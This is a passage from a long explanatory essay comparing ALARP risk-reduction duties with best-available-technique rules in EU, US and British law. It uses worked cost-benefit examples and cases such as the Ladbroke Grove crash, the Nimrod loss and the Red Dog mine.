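This makes the rule less uniform than its reputation suggests. Two neighbouring plants may receive different limits because one has a better boiler. The plant with more room for improvement has to do more, even if its emissions do no more harm than its neighbour's.

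The new text also defines "best" to expressly include human health and climate protection, and it allows a technique to count as available even if nobody in the Union uses or produces it. The aim of reviewing each reference document every eight years has moved from the preamble of the 2010 directive into its binding articles. The exchange of information for one document may now last no more than four years, a limit the combustion review would have exceeded.

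Exceptions for cost are now harder to get and keep. Authorities may not grant one that could put environmental quality standards at risk, and they must reassess each one at least every four years. The Commission must produce a standard method for judging whether costs are disproportionate, and the European Union suggests considering the value of a statistical life, which is much the same as Britain's value of preventing a fatality. Officials who apply a BAT rule may therefore put a monetary value on deaths, but only for sites that ask for an exception.

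These changes do not yet apply to most plants. Existing installations stay under the old provisions until new BAT conclusions appear for their industry or an authority updates their permit, with a final deadline of twelve years. The Commission was due to amend its guidance on reference documents by 1 July 2026. A committee of member states approved the draft on 13 July, according to the European Bureau for Research on Industrial Transformation and Emissions' *BREF News* (2026).

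Governments are already trying to trim the revision, which required each operator to run an audited environmental management system and publish a plan for moving to a cleaner economy. In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), member states agreed in June to seek an end to the compulsory audits and the plans, and to postpone the management systems from 2027 to 2030. These changes would not alter the duty to set the strictest achievable limit. In October the Council and Parliament were still negotiating, according to the legislative tracker BILL's *Simplification of some requirements and reduction of administrative burden* (2026).

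### American benchmarks

American law has several BAT rules, which differ in whose performance sets the benchmark and in how much weight the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may give to cost. The first four below come from the Clean Water Act, largely as Congress wrote it in 1972 and amended it in 1977, and the last two come from the Clean Air Act. Offshore drilling has its own technology rule.

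| Rule | What it covers | Benchmark | Where cost enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practicable control technology | Existing plants' waste water, as a first stage | Average of the best existing plants | EPA compares the total cost with the pollution removed |
| Best conventional pollutant control technology | Ordinary pollutants, such as suspended solids, from existing plants | Further treatment that passes a cost test | EPA asks whether the extra cost is reasonable, partly by comparison with public sewage works |
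| Best available technology economically achievable | Toxic and other non-conventional pollutants from existing plants | The best plant, or a method from another industry | The industry must be able to bear the cost |
| New source performance standards | New plants' waste water | Best demonstrated technology, with zero discharge where practicable | EPA considers cost, including whether it would keep new firms out |
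| Best available control technology | Large new or expanded sources of air pollution where the air meets national standards | The strictest feasible option | The applicant may argue against that option on grounds of cost |
| Maximum achievable control technology | Major sources of hazardous air pollutants | For existing plants, the average of the best-performing 12% | Only when EPA considers going beyond that average |

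In the water rules, EPA sets national limits for a whole category of plants, such as pulp mills or metal finishers. A plant can get different limits if it is fundamentally different from the ones EPA studied, but not because it cannot afford to comply. The Supreme Court confirmed this for the first tier in a 1980 case about stone quarries, even though some firms would probably have to close.

At the first tier, "practicable", EPA makes a limited comparison between the industry's costs and the pollution removed. At the "economically achievable" tier, EPA must consider the cost of controlling toxic pollutants but need not show that the benefits justify it. The standard can be upheld if the industry as a whole can pay for it and stay in business.

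Some "best technology" rules let regulators compare costs with benefits. Another part of the Clean Water Act requires the "best technology available" to protect fish from the cooling-water intakes of power stations. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that EPA could, but did not have to, compare costs with benefits when applying those words, reasoning that the "best" technology might be the one that achieves a result most efficiently.

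The rule for large new sources of air pollution works one project at a time. Applicants used to propose a modest control, which left the regulator to justify anything stricter. In 1987 EPA told permit authorities to start from the other end, and its draft manual of 1990 set out the "top-down" method in five steps:

1. List every control technology available for this kind of source.
2. Strike out those that are technically infeasible for the project.
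3. Rank the rest by how much pollution they remove.
4. Starting at the top, examine each option's energy use, environmental side effects and cost.
5. Choose the most effective option that step four has not ruled out.

The fourth step considers cost, usually in dollars per ton of pollution removed. Analysts also calculate the cost of each extra ton removed compared with the next less stringent option, because an option may look cheap on average while its last few tons are very expensive. The applicant has to show why the top option is unreasonable at its own plant when other plants have paid for it. An ALARP duty-holder does much the same when it lists further measures and defends each omission.

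A dispute over the Red Dog zinc mine in Alaska tested how much evidence that defence requires. The mine wanted more generating capacity. The strictest feasible control would have removed about 90% of the nitrogen oxides, but the state's environmental agency accepted a cheaper one that removed about 30%. It cited the mine's competitiveness, although the owner had declined to provide the financial information needed to judge this. EPA stopped the construction, and in 2004 the Supreme Court upheld EPA by five votes to four. The top-down method comes from guidance rather than the statute, but the state had chosen to use it and had no evidence for departing from its result.

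For hazardous air pollutants, which include mercury and benzene, Congress set the formula in 1990. Suppose an industry has 100 plants. The twelve cleanest emit an average of 5 grams of a pollutant per tonne of product, and the others emit 20 or more. The minimum standard, called the floor, is then about 5 grams for every existing plant. Even a plant among the best twelve has to improve if it emits 7. EPA adds an allowance for normal variation, so that a well-run plant doesn't break the law when its emissions temporarily rise. If there are fewer than 30 plants, EPA averages the best five. A new plant must match the best-controlled similar source.

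EPA does not consider cost when it sets the floor, only when it decides whether to require more than the floor. Power stations are a partial exception, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that EPA had to consider cost before bringing them into the programme. The President can also exempt a plant for up to two years at a time if the necessary technology is not available and the exemption is in the interest of national security. In April 2025 President Trump used this power to exempt dozens of coal-fired plants from tighter limits on mercury and other toxic emissions.

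Congress in effect told EPA to make plants match the best performers in their industry first and to study the remaining harm afterwards. Within eight years of setting a technology standard, EPA must examine the remaining risk and tighten the standard if it does not protect public health with an ample margin of safety.

### Acting before anyone can measure the harm

Congress chose that order because the reverse had largely failed. From 1970 the Clean Air Act had required EPA to identify hazardous air pollutants and set limits that protected health with an ample margin of safety, but by 1990 EPA had regulated only seven. For many pollutants it could not identify a safe level, and applying the statute literally could have closed whole industries. Under the technology rule, EPA issued standards for more than 150 categories of industry in about fifteen years, though it missed many of its deadlines.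 Congress also helped by naming 189 pollutants itself and giving EPA a timetable, but the timetable would have done little if regulators had still had to settle each pollutant's effects on health first.

The law professor Wendy Wagner emphasizes this difference in *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards* (2000). A regulator who sets a limit according to harm has to trace the pollutant from the chimney to the air people breathe, then estimate the dose they receive and the illness it causes. Each step needs science that may not exist, and a company can contest every one in court. A technology standard needs engineering data from working plants, which industry also contests, as the 8,500 comments on Europe's combustion draft suggest. But a dispute over a measurement at a running power station is easier to settle than one over cancer risk at very low doses.

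Howard Latin's *Ideal Versus Real Regulatory Efficiency* (1985) defended uniform standards against economists who called them wasteful because a tonne of pollution does more harm in some places than in others. Latin replied that these critics were comparing uniform standards in practice with tailored standards set by a perfectly informed regulator. A real agency has few staff and poor data, and the firms it regulates gain from delay. If every site can argue for its own limit, the agency has to win hundreds of arguments, usually against people who know the plant better. A cruder, uniform rule may prevent more harm because officials can apply it.

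American pulp mills on the Pacific coast argued that they should not have to treat their waste as thoroughly as mills on small rivers, because the ocean could dilute it and break it down. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 1978. Congress had already tried the other approach, in which states set a quality standard for each river and worked back from it to limits on individual polluters. Under the federal enforcement procedure of that period, only one case had reached the courts in more than two decades. The mills may well have been right about the ocean, and in that case they spent money for little benefit. Latin defends the rule by arguing that letting them prove it would have let every other mill try, and that the cost of all those disputes should be included in the comparison.

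Uniform limits are also easier to enforce. An inspector compares a reading from the chimney with the limit in the permit and doesn't have to prove harm, whereas the alkali works' neighbours did. The reading can still be disputed, but the European Union now forbids correcting it by more than the measuring method's uncertainty.

A steelworks that must spend €10 million on filters will mind less if its rivals must spend it too. A common standard also makes it harder for a region to attract factories by regulating them leniently. The European Commission says one aim of its reference documents is to limit such imbalances. Europe has only partly achieved this, because authorities chose different points within the ranges and judged exceptions by different methods. This is one reason the rules were made stricter in 2024.

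*Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection* (2005), by David Driesen, offers a reason why a firm should pay more to prevent harm than the harm is worth. Driesen defends what American lawyers call the feasibility principle, under which regulators make a standard as strict as they can without causing widespread plant closures. Pollution can kill or disable particular people, while the cost of controlling it is usually spread thinly through slightly higher prices and slightly lower profits. Driesen therefore thinks it fair to tighten the standard even when the total cost exceeds the estimated benefit. The argument weakens once factories start to close, because regulation then also seriously harms particular people, the workers who lose their jobs.

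That gives BAT rules a principled stopping point, which the word "best" alone does not. It works better for mercury than for a bad smell, because being able to spread the cost is a strong reason to prevent death or serious illness but a much weaker reason to prevent a nuisance. It also requires regulators to predict closures, which industries have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

The benchmark can also rise without a new discovery about harm. When several plants adopt a better catalyst, their results go into the next round of questionnaires, and the range for everybody can tighten. The American top-down method can respond faster because each new permit adds to the list of controls that the next applicant has to consider, and the EPA keeps a national database of past decisions for this purpose. Firms that sell pollution controls gain a market whenever a leading plant proves that their product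 works. But a firm that expects a stricter limit may prefer not to find out how clean its plant could be. For existing plants, the benchmark rises only when officials revise the standard, which they often do late.

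## One plant under both rules

ALARP and BAT rules can require very different spending at the same plant. Suppose a factory with 1,000 neighbours emits a pollutant that will kill one of them every 50 years on average. The factory will run for another 30 years, so the expected number of deaths is 0.6. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, and later deaths count as much as earlier ones, eliminating the pollutant would be worth £1.2 million.

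The owner could take four measures. The industry's best plants already use A, B and C, while D has worked only at pilot scale.

| Measure | Cost | Share of original risk removed | Expected deaths avoided over 30 years | Benefit | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0.2 million | 50% | 0.3 | £600,000 | 0.33 |
| B | £1 million | 30% | 0.18 | £360,000 | 2.8 |
| C | £3 million | 15% | 0.09 | £180,000 | 17 |
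| D | £10 million | 4% | 0.024 | £48,000 | 208 |

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies only A. ALARP with a disproportion factor of 2 also requires only A, because B costs 2.8 times its benefit. With a factor of 10, ALARP requires A and B. A BAT rule requires A, B and C because the best plants use them, but not D, because the industry can't yet use it at full scale. The owner spends £0.2 million to prevent 0.3 expected deaths with A alone, £1.2 million to prevent 0.48 with A and B, and £4.2 million to prevent 0.57 with A, B and C.

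Each neighbour faces a yearly risk of one in 50,000. That is inside HSE's tolerable band, where the right factor is unsettled. B needs a factor of only about 3, so a regulator would probably insist on B. C needs a factor of 17, well above the maximum of 10 that HSE once suggested.

The ALARP result also depends on how the owner groups the measures. Suppose a manufacturer sells B and C only as a single unit, which costs £4 million and brings a benefit of £540,000. The ratio is 7.4, so ALARP at a factor of 10 requires the unit, although C on its own would fail. An owner who wanted to avoid B could present it only as a package with D, which would fail because the package would cost 27 times its benefit. An inspector therefore has to check which measures the owner could buy separately.

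### Fewer neighbours, or many more

Suppose the same factory stood on a moor with 100 neighbours, or in a city with 30,000. Each neighbour's exposure and risk would be the same as before, but the total benefit of every measure would be a tenth as large on the moor and thirty times as large in the city.

| Rule | Moor (100 neighbours) | Original site (1,000) | City (30,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cost-benefit analysis | Nothing | A | A, B, C |
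| ALARP, factor of 2 | Nothing | A | A, B, C |
| ALARP, factor of 10 | A | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| BAT | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |

On the moor, even A costs 3.3 times its benefit, so ALARP at a factor of 2 requires nothing. BAT still requires three measures, which together cost about £74 million for each expected death they prevent. In the city, the same three measures prevent about 17 deaths at roughly £250,000 each, and even ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies them. ALARP at a factor of 10 also requires D, which costs 6.9 times its benefit there. BAT does not require D, however many people live nearby, until someone makes it work on an industrial scale.

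In practice, the owner of the city plant might still not have to adopt D. A, B and C reduce each neighbour's risk to one in a million a year, the edge of the broadly acceptable band. HSE usually expects nothing further there, and a factor of about 2 would be more usual than 10. D might also fail at full scale. If it has an even chance of working, its expected benefit halves and its ratio of cost to benefit rises to about 14. But an owner under ALARP still has to investigate D and give a reason for rejecting it, while an owner under a BAT rule can ignore it.

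At a factor of 10, ALARP starts to require C at about 1,700 neighbours. Making the pollutant 1.7 times as deadly has the same effect as adding 700 neighbours. A modest error in the toxicology could therefore change what the owner has to buy under ALARP, whereas the BAT result doesn't depend on the toxicology.

### Where the rules overlap

In practice each rule includes elements of the other. If HSE recognises C as relevant good practice, an ALARP duty-holder has to start from C, and HSE won't accept the ratio of 17 as a reason to leave it out. A new factory would then need A, B and C under both rules. HSE wouldn't recognise C just because the best plants use it, since British safety inspectors don't normally enforce best practice. C would first have to become ordinary practice at competent plants. The owner of an old factory could still argue that fitting C isn't reasonably practicable.

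Under the European BAT rule, the owner of the plant on the moor could ask the authority for an exception, because C costs 167 times its benefit there and the location is plausibly the reason. If the authority agreed, the plant might have to fit only A and B, which would still be more than ALARP requires.

So the two rules differ most when the best plants use a measure that isn't yet good practice, like C, and few people are at risk, as on the moor. Two existing regimes, for British nuclear sites and American offshore drilling, bring the rules closer together.

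### British nuclear sites

A British nuclear site has to satisfy both rules. ONR enforces the ALARP duty, which covers the safety of workers and the public. In England, the Environment Agency requires BAT for radioactive waste and discharges. The industrial version of BAT may also apply to any ordinary industrial plant on the site, such as a large set of backup generators.

The nuclear version of BAT works differently from the industrial one. Its purpose is to keep the public's radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), taking economic and social factors into account. The Environment Agency's *Principles of optimisation in the management and disposal of radioactive waste* (2010) told operators to consider what more they could do to reduce doses, and to do it unless the drawbacks were grossly disproportionate to the benefits. On this account, operators have reached BAT when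 any further technique would fail that test.

That is the same test as ALARP's. The agency derived it from the words "economic feasibility" in an international definition of BAT, and kept the phrase about gross disproportion partly for consistency with HSE. So if the invented factory's pollutant were radioactive, C might not count as BAT because it costs 17 times its benefit, even though the best plants use it.

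For such cases, the agency preferred a documented judgement by experienced people. It did not expect operators to settle them by arithmetic, partly because harm in the distant future is hard to price and it was unclear which disproportion factor to use. The detail required depended on the risk. A nuclear plant might need a full study of the options, while a small user of radioactive materials might need only a short description showing that it followed recognised standards.

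The two duties still differ in what an assessor may count. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of Working* (November 2025), a set of principles drawn up with regulators and the nuclear industry, explains the difference. Under ALARP, only the risk and sacrifice associated with the duty-holder's own business are relevant to whether it has complied. Under BAT, the assessor may also consider wider social, economic and environmental effects.

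Suppose measure C uses limestone from another company's quarry, and the quarrying spoils a valley. An environmental regulator could count the damage to the valley as a reason not to require C. Under ALARP, neither the damage nor any benefit to the town from the quarry's jobs is relevant to compliance. ONR can consider some wider matters later, when it decides how to respond to a firm's compliance or non-compliance. For example, it might consider how a decision affects risks at several firms, provided it has the authority and the expertise. Under the principles, a finding of less than full compliance does not automatically halt a project or lead to enforcement.

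The department acted because firms had complained that they could not tell when "enough evidence is enough". Some had responded by being too cautious, which could increase a different risk or delay a project. One cause was the habit of making a pessimistic assumption at each stage of a calculation. In the invented factory, an analyst might double each of three estimates: how much pollutant escapes, how much of it people breathe in, and how deadly it is. The estimated harm would then be eight times too high, and C's ratio would fall from 17 to about 2. ALARP at a factor of 10 would now require C, although the actual danger had not changed.

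Under the principles, both sides should compare such calculations with the actual risk of harm and match the effort spent on proof to the size of the risk. The principles also encourage firms to copy a solution that regulators have accepted elsewhere, including abroad or in another industry, instead of analysing the hazard afresh.

As the department says, none of this changes the law. ONR welcomed the document in *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* but added that it had long worked this way. It has set up a policy team and runs workshops for inspectors and firms on what relevant good practice means. If ONR is right about its record, the problem is how individual inspectors and engineers apply the rules, and workshops may help more than another set of principles.

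### American waters

American offshore law combines a best-technology requirement with a cost test. Since 1978, the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act has obliged the government to require the "best available and safest technologies", or BAST, wherever equipment failure would significantly affect safety, health or the environment. The duty covers all new drilling and production, and existing operations where practicable. The technology must be economically feasible, and the requirement does not apply where the extra benefits are "clearly insufficient" to justify the extra costs.

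Congress did not explain how to apply the exception. The National Academies' *Best Available and Safest Technologies for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2013) points out that the Act has no guidelines for comparing costs and benefits. The report interprets "safest" as technology that reduces risk to a point consistent with ALARP. It also says that few technologies are likely to be best everywhere, because offshore operations range from old platforms in shallow water to wells in very deep water.

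The regulator at the time was the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), part of the Interior Department. BSEE's *Best Available and Safest Technologies (BAST) Determination Process* (2015) set out how the agency would choose a technology. Each year the director would look for safety problems, such as a run of equipment failures, that better technology might solve. An outside body would then form groups of experts to compare the equipment on the market and recommend a level of performance. BSEE would do the cost-benefit analysis itself. If the benefits did not outweigh the costs, it would drop the proposal and try something else, such as a safety alert.

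That is a harder test for the technology to pass than the one Congress wrote. The Act makes an exception only if the benefits are *clearly* insufficient, which suggests that a measure costing slightly more than its benefit should still go ahead. Under BSEE's procedure, any shortfall was a reason to stop. If the invented factory were an oil platform with the same costs and benefits, only A would pass, and the best-available-technology rule would require less than ALARP does at a factor of 10.

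BSEE accepted that laboratory tests may sometimes be enough to prove a technology, so D's pilot trials might count for this platform. But BSEE also required the technology to be on the market on reasonable terms, and D would fail both that condition and the cost test.

Most operators never reach this procedure. Under BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016), an operator that follows the existing regulations is considered to be using BAST until the director decides that another technology is necessary. Operators had pressed for this during the consultation. The regulations incorporate more than 100 industry standards. According to the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023), BSEE often fell behind the latest editions because changing a regulation takes so long. An operator can therefore meet its duty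 to use the best technology by following a standard that the industry has already replaced.

BSEE's *Best Available and Safest Technologies (BAST)* describes a newer procedure meant to find such gaps. Staff choose a type of equipment, decide how well it should perform, and compare that level of performance with the regulations.

In the British North Sea, the operator does this work in its safety case. If a platform there lacked C, the operator would have to justify leaving it out, whereas in American waters BSEE would have to show that the industry should fit it.

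The sociologist Hopkins (2015) argues in *The Need for a General Duty of Care* that the British arrangement gives the regulator more leverage. The regulator can reject an operator's proposed procedure because it falls short of good practice, without having to find a specific rule it would break. Hopkins credits this leverage for higher standards of fire protection on rigs in British waters than in the Gulf of Mexico. But he gives no figures, and higher standards alone do not show that fewer people die.

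A dispute on land shows the leverage better. In 2009, after a disaster at BP's Texas City refinery, the American workplace safety agency proposed $87 million in new fines, partly over relief valves that did not meet an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a recommended practice. The company agreed to follow it for new valves but not for existing ones, and added that existing valves at most American refineries didn't comply either. Hopkins thinks such arguments would be useless under ALARP, because the question would be whether BP had done all it reasonably could. That goes a little too far, because what most refineries do is evidence of good practice, so BP's last point would have had some force in Britain too.

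Hopkins also reports that the British offshore regulator championed cost-benefit analysis when it introduced safety cases, but came to rely more on good industry practice because the calculations raised so many problems. In that respect ALARP has moved towards BAT, while American law has moved towards ALARP. Hopkins had wondered whether BSEE could create an ALARP duty by regulation, without waiting for Congress, and in April 2016 BSEE issued a rule that comes close. It tells operators to use recognised engineering practices that reduce risks to the "lowest level practicable", and it is still in force in the August 2026 text of the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The law firm Van Ness Feldman, in *BSEE's Well Control Rule Mandates Risk Reduction*, noted that this clause had attracted little attention and might be difficult for the industry. The clause applies alongside the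 BAST rule and has no test of gross disproportion, so it is unclear how much an operator must spend to satisfy it.

In *Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*, Bennear (2015) found the same convergence on a larger scale. The United States, Britain and Norway were all arriving at a mixture of strict liability, detailed rules and duties to manage risk, though they adopted these elements at different times.

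The United States no longer has a separate offshore safety regulator, which widens one of its differences from Britain. Like Britain after Piper Alpha, it created one after the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster of 2010, but in July 2026 the Interior Department merged that regulator, BSEE, with the bureau that leases offshore areas to oil companies (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Former investigators had warned that this could weaken safety oversight. The National Academies' 2023 study found no compelling evidence that BSEE or its predecessor had acted improperly, so the danger may be small. But under the BAST rule the government weighs safety against cost, and the merged agency will do this while also managing the leases.

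### Three disputes

The choice between the rules depends largely on three disputed matters. One is whether anybody can trust the weighing of cost against risk. The invented factory has exact figures, but a real owner would supply most of them, and an estimate of deaths that is 1.7 times too low can change the decision on C under ALARP.

A uniform standard also wastes money. BAT requires C in both places, at £3 million each, though C would prevent 2.7 expected deaths in the city and only 0.009 on the moor.

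The last is how the rules change over time. C may spread from the best plants to ordinary ones, and D may become cheap and reliable. Either rule could then require more of the owner, even though the neighbours are in no greater danger. Regulators could also take so long to respond that the factory closes first.

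## Can the weighing of cost against risk be trusted?

ALARP requires an estimate of how likely an accident is, and the worst accidents have very little data behind them. The estimate usually comes from the firm that would have to pay for the safety measure. Even people who accept the estimate may disagree about how far the cost must exceed the benefit to be grossly disproportionate.

### Estimating rare accidents

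In HSE's example of the chemical plant, the most that the owner should have to spend rises in direct proportion to the yearly chance of an explosion. A tenfold error in that chance therefore produces a tenfold error in the spending. With 25 years of operation and a factor of 10, the results are:

| Yearly chance of an explosion | Justified spending |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | £930,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | £93,000 |
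| 1 in a million | £9,300 |

Suppose a redesign would eliminate the risk for £300,000. The owner must pay for it if the chance is one in 10,000 but not if it is one in 100,000, and the threshold is about one in 31,000.

The plant's own history is almost no help in estimating the chance of a rare accident. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n years without an accident, one can be 95% confident that the yearly chance of one is below 3/n. After 25 such years, the owner can be confident only that the chance is below about one in eight. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 accident-free years, or 300 from each of a thousand identical plants.

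Analysts therefore build the estimate from the failure rates of parts, which they know better. Suppose a tank overflows only if two valves fail together, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both valves fail one time in 10,000. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both valves, such as a fitter installing the same wrong part in both, they fail together about one time in 1,000. Overlooking that shared cause makes the estimate about ten times too low.

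Experts assessing the same risk can disagree widely. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen et al., 2002) describes a European exercise in which seven teams analysed one ammonia plant and produced very different frequencies for the same accidents. After the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight, with engineers giving the higher figures and managers the lower ones. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

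Defenders of ALARP can reply that most decisions never depend on such a number, because good practice comes first. When a decision does depend on it, the owner only needs to know whether the frequency is above or below the switching value. If the redesign cost £5,000, the owner should pay for it at any frequency in the table. The disproportion factor also leaves some room for error. A factor of 10 compensates for a tenfold underestimate, but a factor of 2 does not, and neither would cover an error as large as that of NASA's managers, who were wrong by a factor of more than a thousand.

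### Train protection

British Rail did a calculation of this kind in the 1990s. In December 1988 a crash at Clapham Junction in London killed 35 people, and Anthony Hidden's inquiry recommended fitting automatic train protection (ATP) to much of the network within five years. The existing warning system sounded a horn in the cab as the train approached a caution or red signal, but a driver who acknowledged the horn could carry on. ATP works out how fast the train can go and still stop in time, and brakes if the driver goes faster. It would prevent most crashes in which a driver passes a red signal, though it would not have prevented the Clapham crash, which faulty wiring caused.

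British Rail tried ATP on two routes. In 1994, British Rail and the new track company, Railtrack, reported that fitting it across the whole network would cost about £14 million for each life saved. The official value of preventing a road death was then below £1 million, so ATP would have cost at least 14 times its benefit, more than even Locke's highest factor would allow. Ministers accepted that the railway should not fit it network-wide.

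In September 1997 an express passed a red signal at Southall in west London and hit a freight train, killing seven people. In October 1999 a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, on the same main line, and collided head-on with another express. That crash killed 31 people.

Southall is poor evidence against the calculation, because the fault lay in how the railway ran its equipment. The line was one of the two trial routes and the express already had ATP, but nobody had switched it on, partly because not all drivers had been trained to use it. The ordinary warning system was also out of order.

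The commuter train at Ladbroke Grove had no ATP. Its operator, Thames Trains, had decided against fitting the system after commissioning a cost-benefit analysis that did not support it. The inquiry into the crash, led by Lord Cullen, who had also led the Piper Alpha inquiry, confirmed that the figures did not support ATP. But drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. The signal was hard to see, Railtrack had not dealt with the problem, and the driver had qualified only two weeks earlier after inadequate training. Making one signal easier to see costs very little compared with ATP. ALARP already required Railtrack to look for cheap measures like that, so the main failure was in applying the rule.

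The railway also had a cheaper option than full ATP. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) brakes a train that passes a protected signal at red or approaches it too fast, though it is less effective at high speed. Estimates at the time suggested TPWS would save roughly two-thirds of the lives that ATP would, at a much lower cost. The government made it compulsory in August 1999, two months before Ladbroke Grove, with a deadline at the end of 2003. An analysis that compares only full ATP with no ATP leaves out this option, however accurate its figures are.

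In 2001 a joint inquiry by Lord Cullen and John Uff, who had investigated Southall, supported TPWS. It also recommended full protection for the fastest lines, while accepting that cost-benefit analysis did not justify it. The recommendation for full protection is harder for ALARP's defenders to explain. Either public anger influenced the inquiry, or the official value of a death leaves out something people care about when a train crash kills dozens of strangers at once. HSE's separate criterion for disasters suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

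### When the firm does the sums

A duty-holder under ALARP often wants to avoid paying for further safety measures, much as NASA's managers wanted the shuttle to fly. The regulator may not have enough staff to check every figure the duty-holder provides.

A firm can also run the calculation backwards to justify removing protection. Suppose the owner of the factory tank has fitted the shut-off valve, which costs £1,500 a year and brings £1,000 of benefit. The owner might argue that removing it would save £1,500 and add only £1,000 of expected harm. Engineers call this "reverse ALARP". It drops the extra weight given to safety, because the owner had to fit the valve when it cost less than three times its benefit, but could remove it simply because it costs more than its benefit.

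HSE rejects this argument for removing a safety measure, partly because a measure already in place is evidently practicable. The sums are usually misleading as well. Most of a valve's cost may be purchase and installation, which the owner can't recover. If upkeep is £200 a year, removing the valve saves £200 and adds £1,000 of harm. HSE is similarly wary of a firm that lets a safety system decay and then says that repairing it isn't worth the money. A firm may still drop a measure that went beyond what the law required, so the dispute is then about what the law did require.

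The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto an air duct that was very hot. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence the year before, and the defence technology company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

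*The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. Its writers had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems had left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified" without making this clear to its customer. The ministry's team did not check the work properly, and QinetiQ failed to provide real independent scrutiny.

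The hazard was wrongly dismissed before anyone could weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it, so in that sense the rule was not at fault. But a regime that relies on the duty-holder's own document is weak where the duty-holder is complacent and the checker is not independent. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and call them "risk cases", so that authors would look for danger instead of setting out to prove safety. He also recommended an independent military airworthiness regulator, which the ministry set up in 2010. A comparison with good aircraft design, which keeps fuel away from hot surfaces, might have caught the problem without any calculation of probability.

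In the nuclear industry, self-interest can lead firms to overspend on safety instead of understating the risk. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report commissioned by the British government, found that nuclear firms often add controls they think unnecessary because arguing with the regulator would take more effort. Many face little competition, so they have weak reasons to cut costs. A large majority of their ALARP assessments rest on qualitative arguments, and few include a cost-benefit analysis.

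### How much is gross?

Fingleton reports that, in nuclear practice, the disproportion factor is 10 at the top of the tolerable band and 1 at the bottom. For a member of the public, the top is a yearly risk of one in 10,000 and the bottom is one in a million. How the factor rises between these two points can decide what a firm must buy.

Two reasonable ways of calculating the factor lead to opposite decisions about measure B, which costs £1 million, or 2.8 times its benefit. The neighbours of the invented factory each face a yearly risk of one in 50,000. If the factor rises in a straight line with the risk, it is about 2.7 at that point, so ALARP narrowly does not require B. If the factor instead rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in risk, it is about 6.9, and the owner must buy B.

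In *On the ALARP Approach to Risk Management* (2001), the engineer Robert Melchers criticised the looseness of words like "reasonably", which leave a great deal to judgement. The people at risk may never learn how that judgement was made, and Melchers wanted the process to be more open to public scrutiny.

The economist Michael Jones-Lee and the risk researcher Terje Aven discussed what gross disproportion means in *ALARP: What Does It Really Mean?* (2011). An economist needs a reason why a firm should have to pay more for a measure than it is worth, and one possible reason is that ordinary calculations neglect uncertainty.

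The chemical plant shows how uncertainty can justify a factor. Suppose an analyst thinks that yearly chances of one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million are equally likely. Their average is about one in 27,000, because the worst case dominates it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies 3.7 times as much spending with this average as with the middle figure, so using the middle figure with a factor of about 4 gives almost the same answer. On this reasoning, a firm that has already averaged over the possibilities, or made pessimistic assumptions throughout, should use a smaller factor.

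Ben Ale, Des Hartford and David Slater were more hostile to cost-benefit analysis. In *ALARP and CBA All in the Same Game* (2015), they objected to treating it as if it could settle what ALARP requires, which is also a legal and moral question. They have a point about firms that use a weak estimate to justify doing nothing. But people who refuse to calculate still weigh cost against benefit. An inspector who thinks it absurd to spend £1 million on preventing five bruised knees has done so without writing down the figures.

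### The dispute over one word

In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011), the Supreme Court heard the case of Stephanie Baker, whose hearing was damaged by years of work among knitting machines. The noise was between 85 and 90 decibels, and an official code of 1972 had treated 90 as the limit. The court found for the employers by three votes to two. Lord Mance, in the majority, called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on a law that requires employers simply to do all that is reasonably practicable.

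According to Fingleton, lawyers disagree about whether this remark binds other courts. The case concerned the Factories Act 1961, and the employers would probably have won with or without the word "gross", which is a reason to doubt that the remark is binding. HSE and ONR have kept "gross" in their guidance.

Fingleton's report, published in November 2025, recommended regulations to end the uncertainty (Recommendation 8). A firm could refuse a measure even if its cost was not grossly disproportionate. The test would be what is proportionate, considering the hazard, its likelihood, how many people it might harm and how badly, and the cost, time and difficulty of the measure. It would also consider official guidance and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. Considering the effect on desirable activities would be new to ALARP, though a 2006 Act already lets judges do so in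 negligence claims.

If "proportionate" meant a factor of 1, the owner of the chemical plant in HSE's example would have to spend at most £9,283 to eliminate the risk of explosion, instead of about £93,000. But the recommendation doesn't specify how much weight each consideration should get, and a court could still favour safety. The new test might therefore be even harder to predict than the old one.

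Fingleton also argues that Britain is an outlier because other countries do not use the concept of gross disproportion. That may be true of nuclear regulation, but in other areas of safety law, Ireland's petroleum guidance and Norway's offshore rules both contain a version of it.

The law firm Burges Salmon welcomed the proposal, but it was hardly neutral. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, an article for the firm, Nail (2025) notes that the recommended test is in substance the one the firm had submitted to the review.

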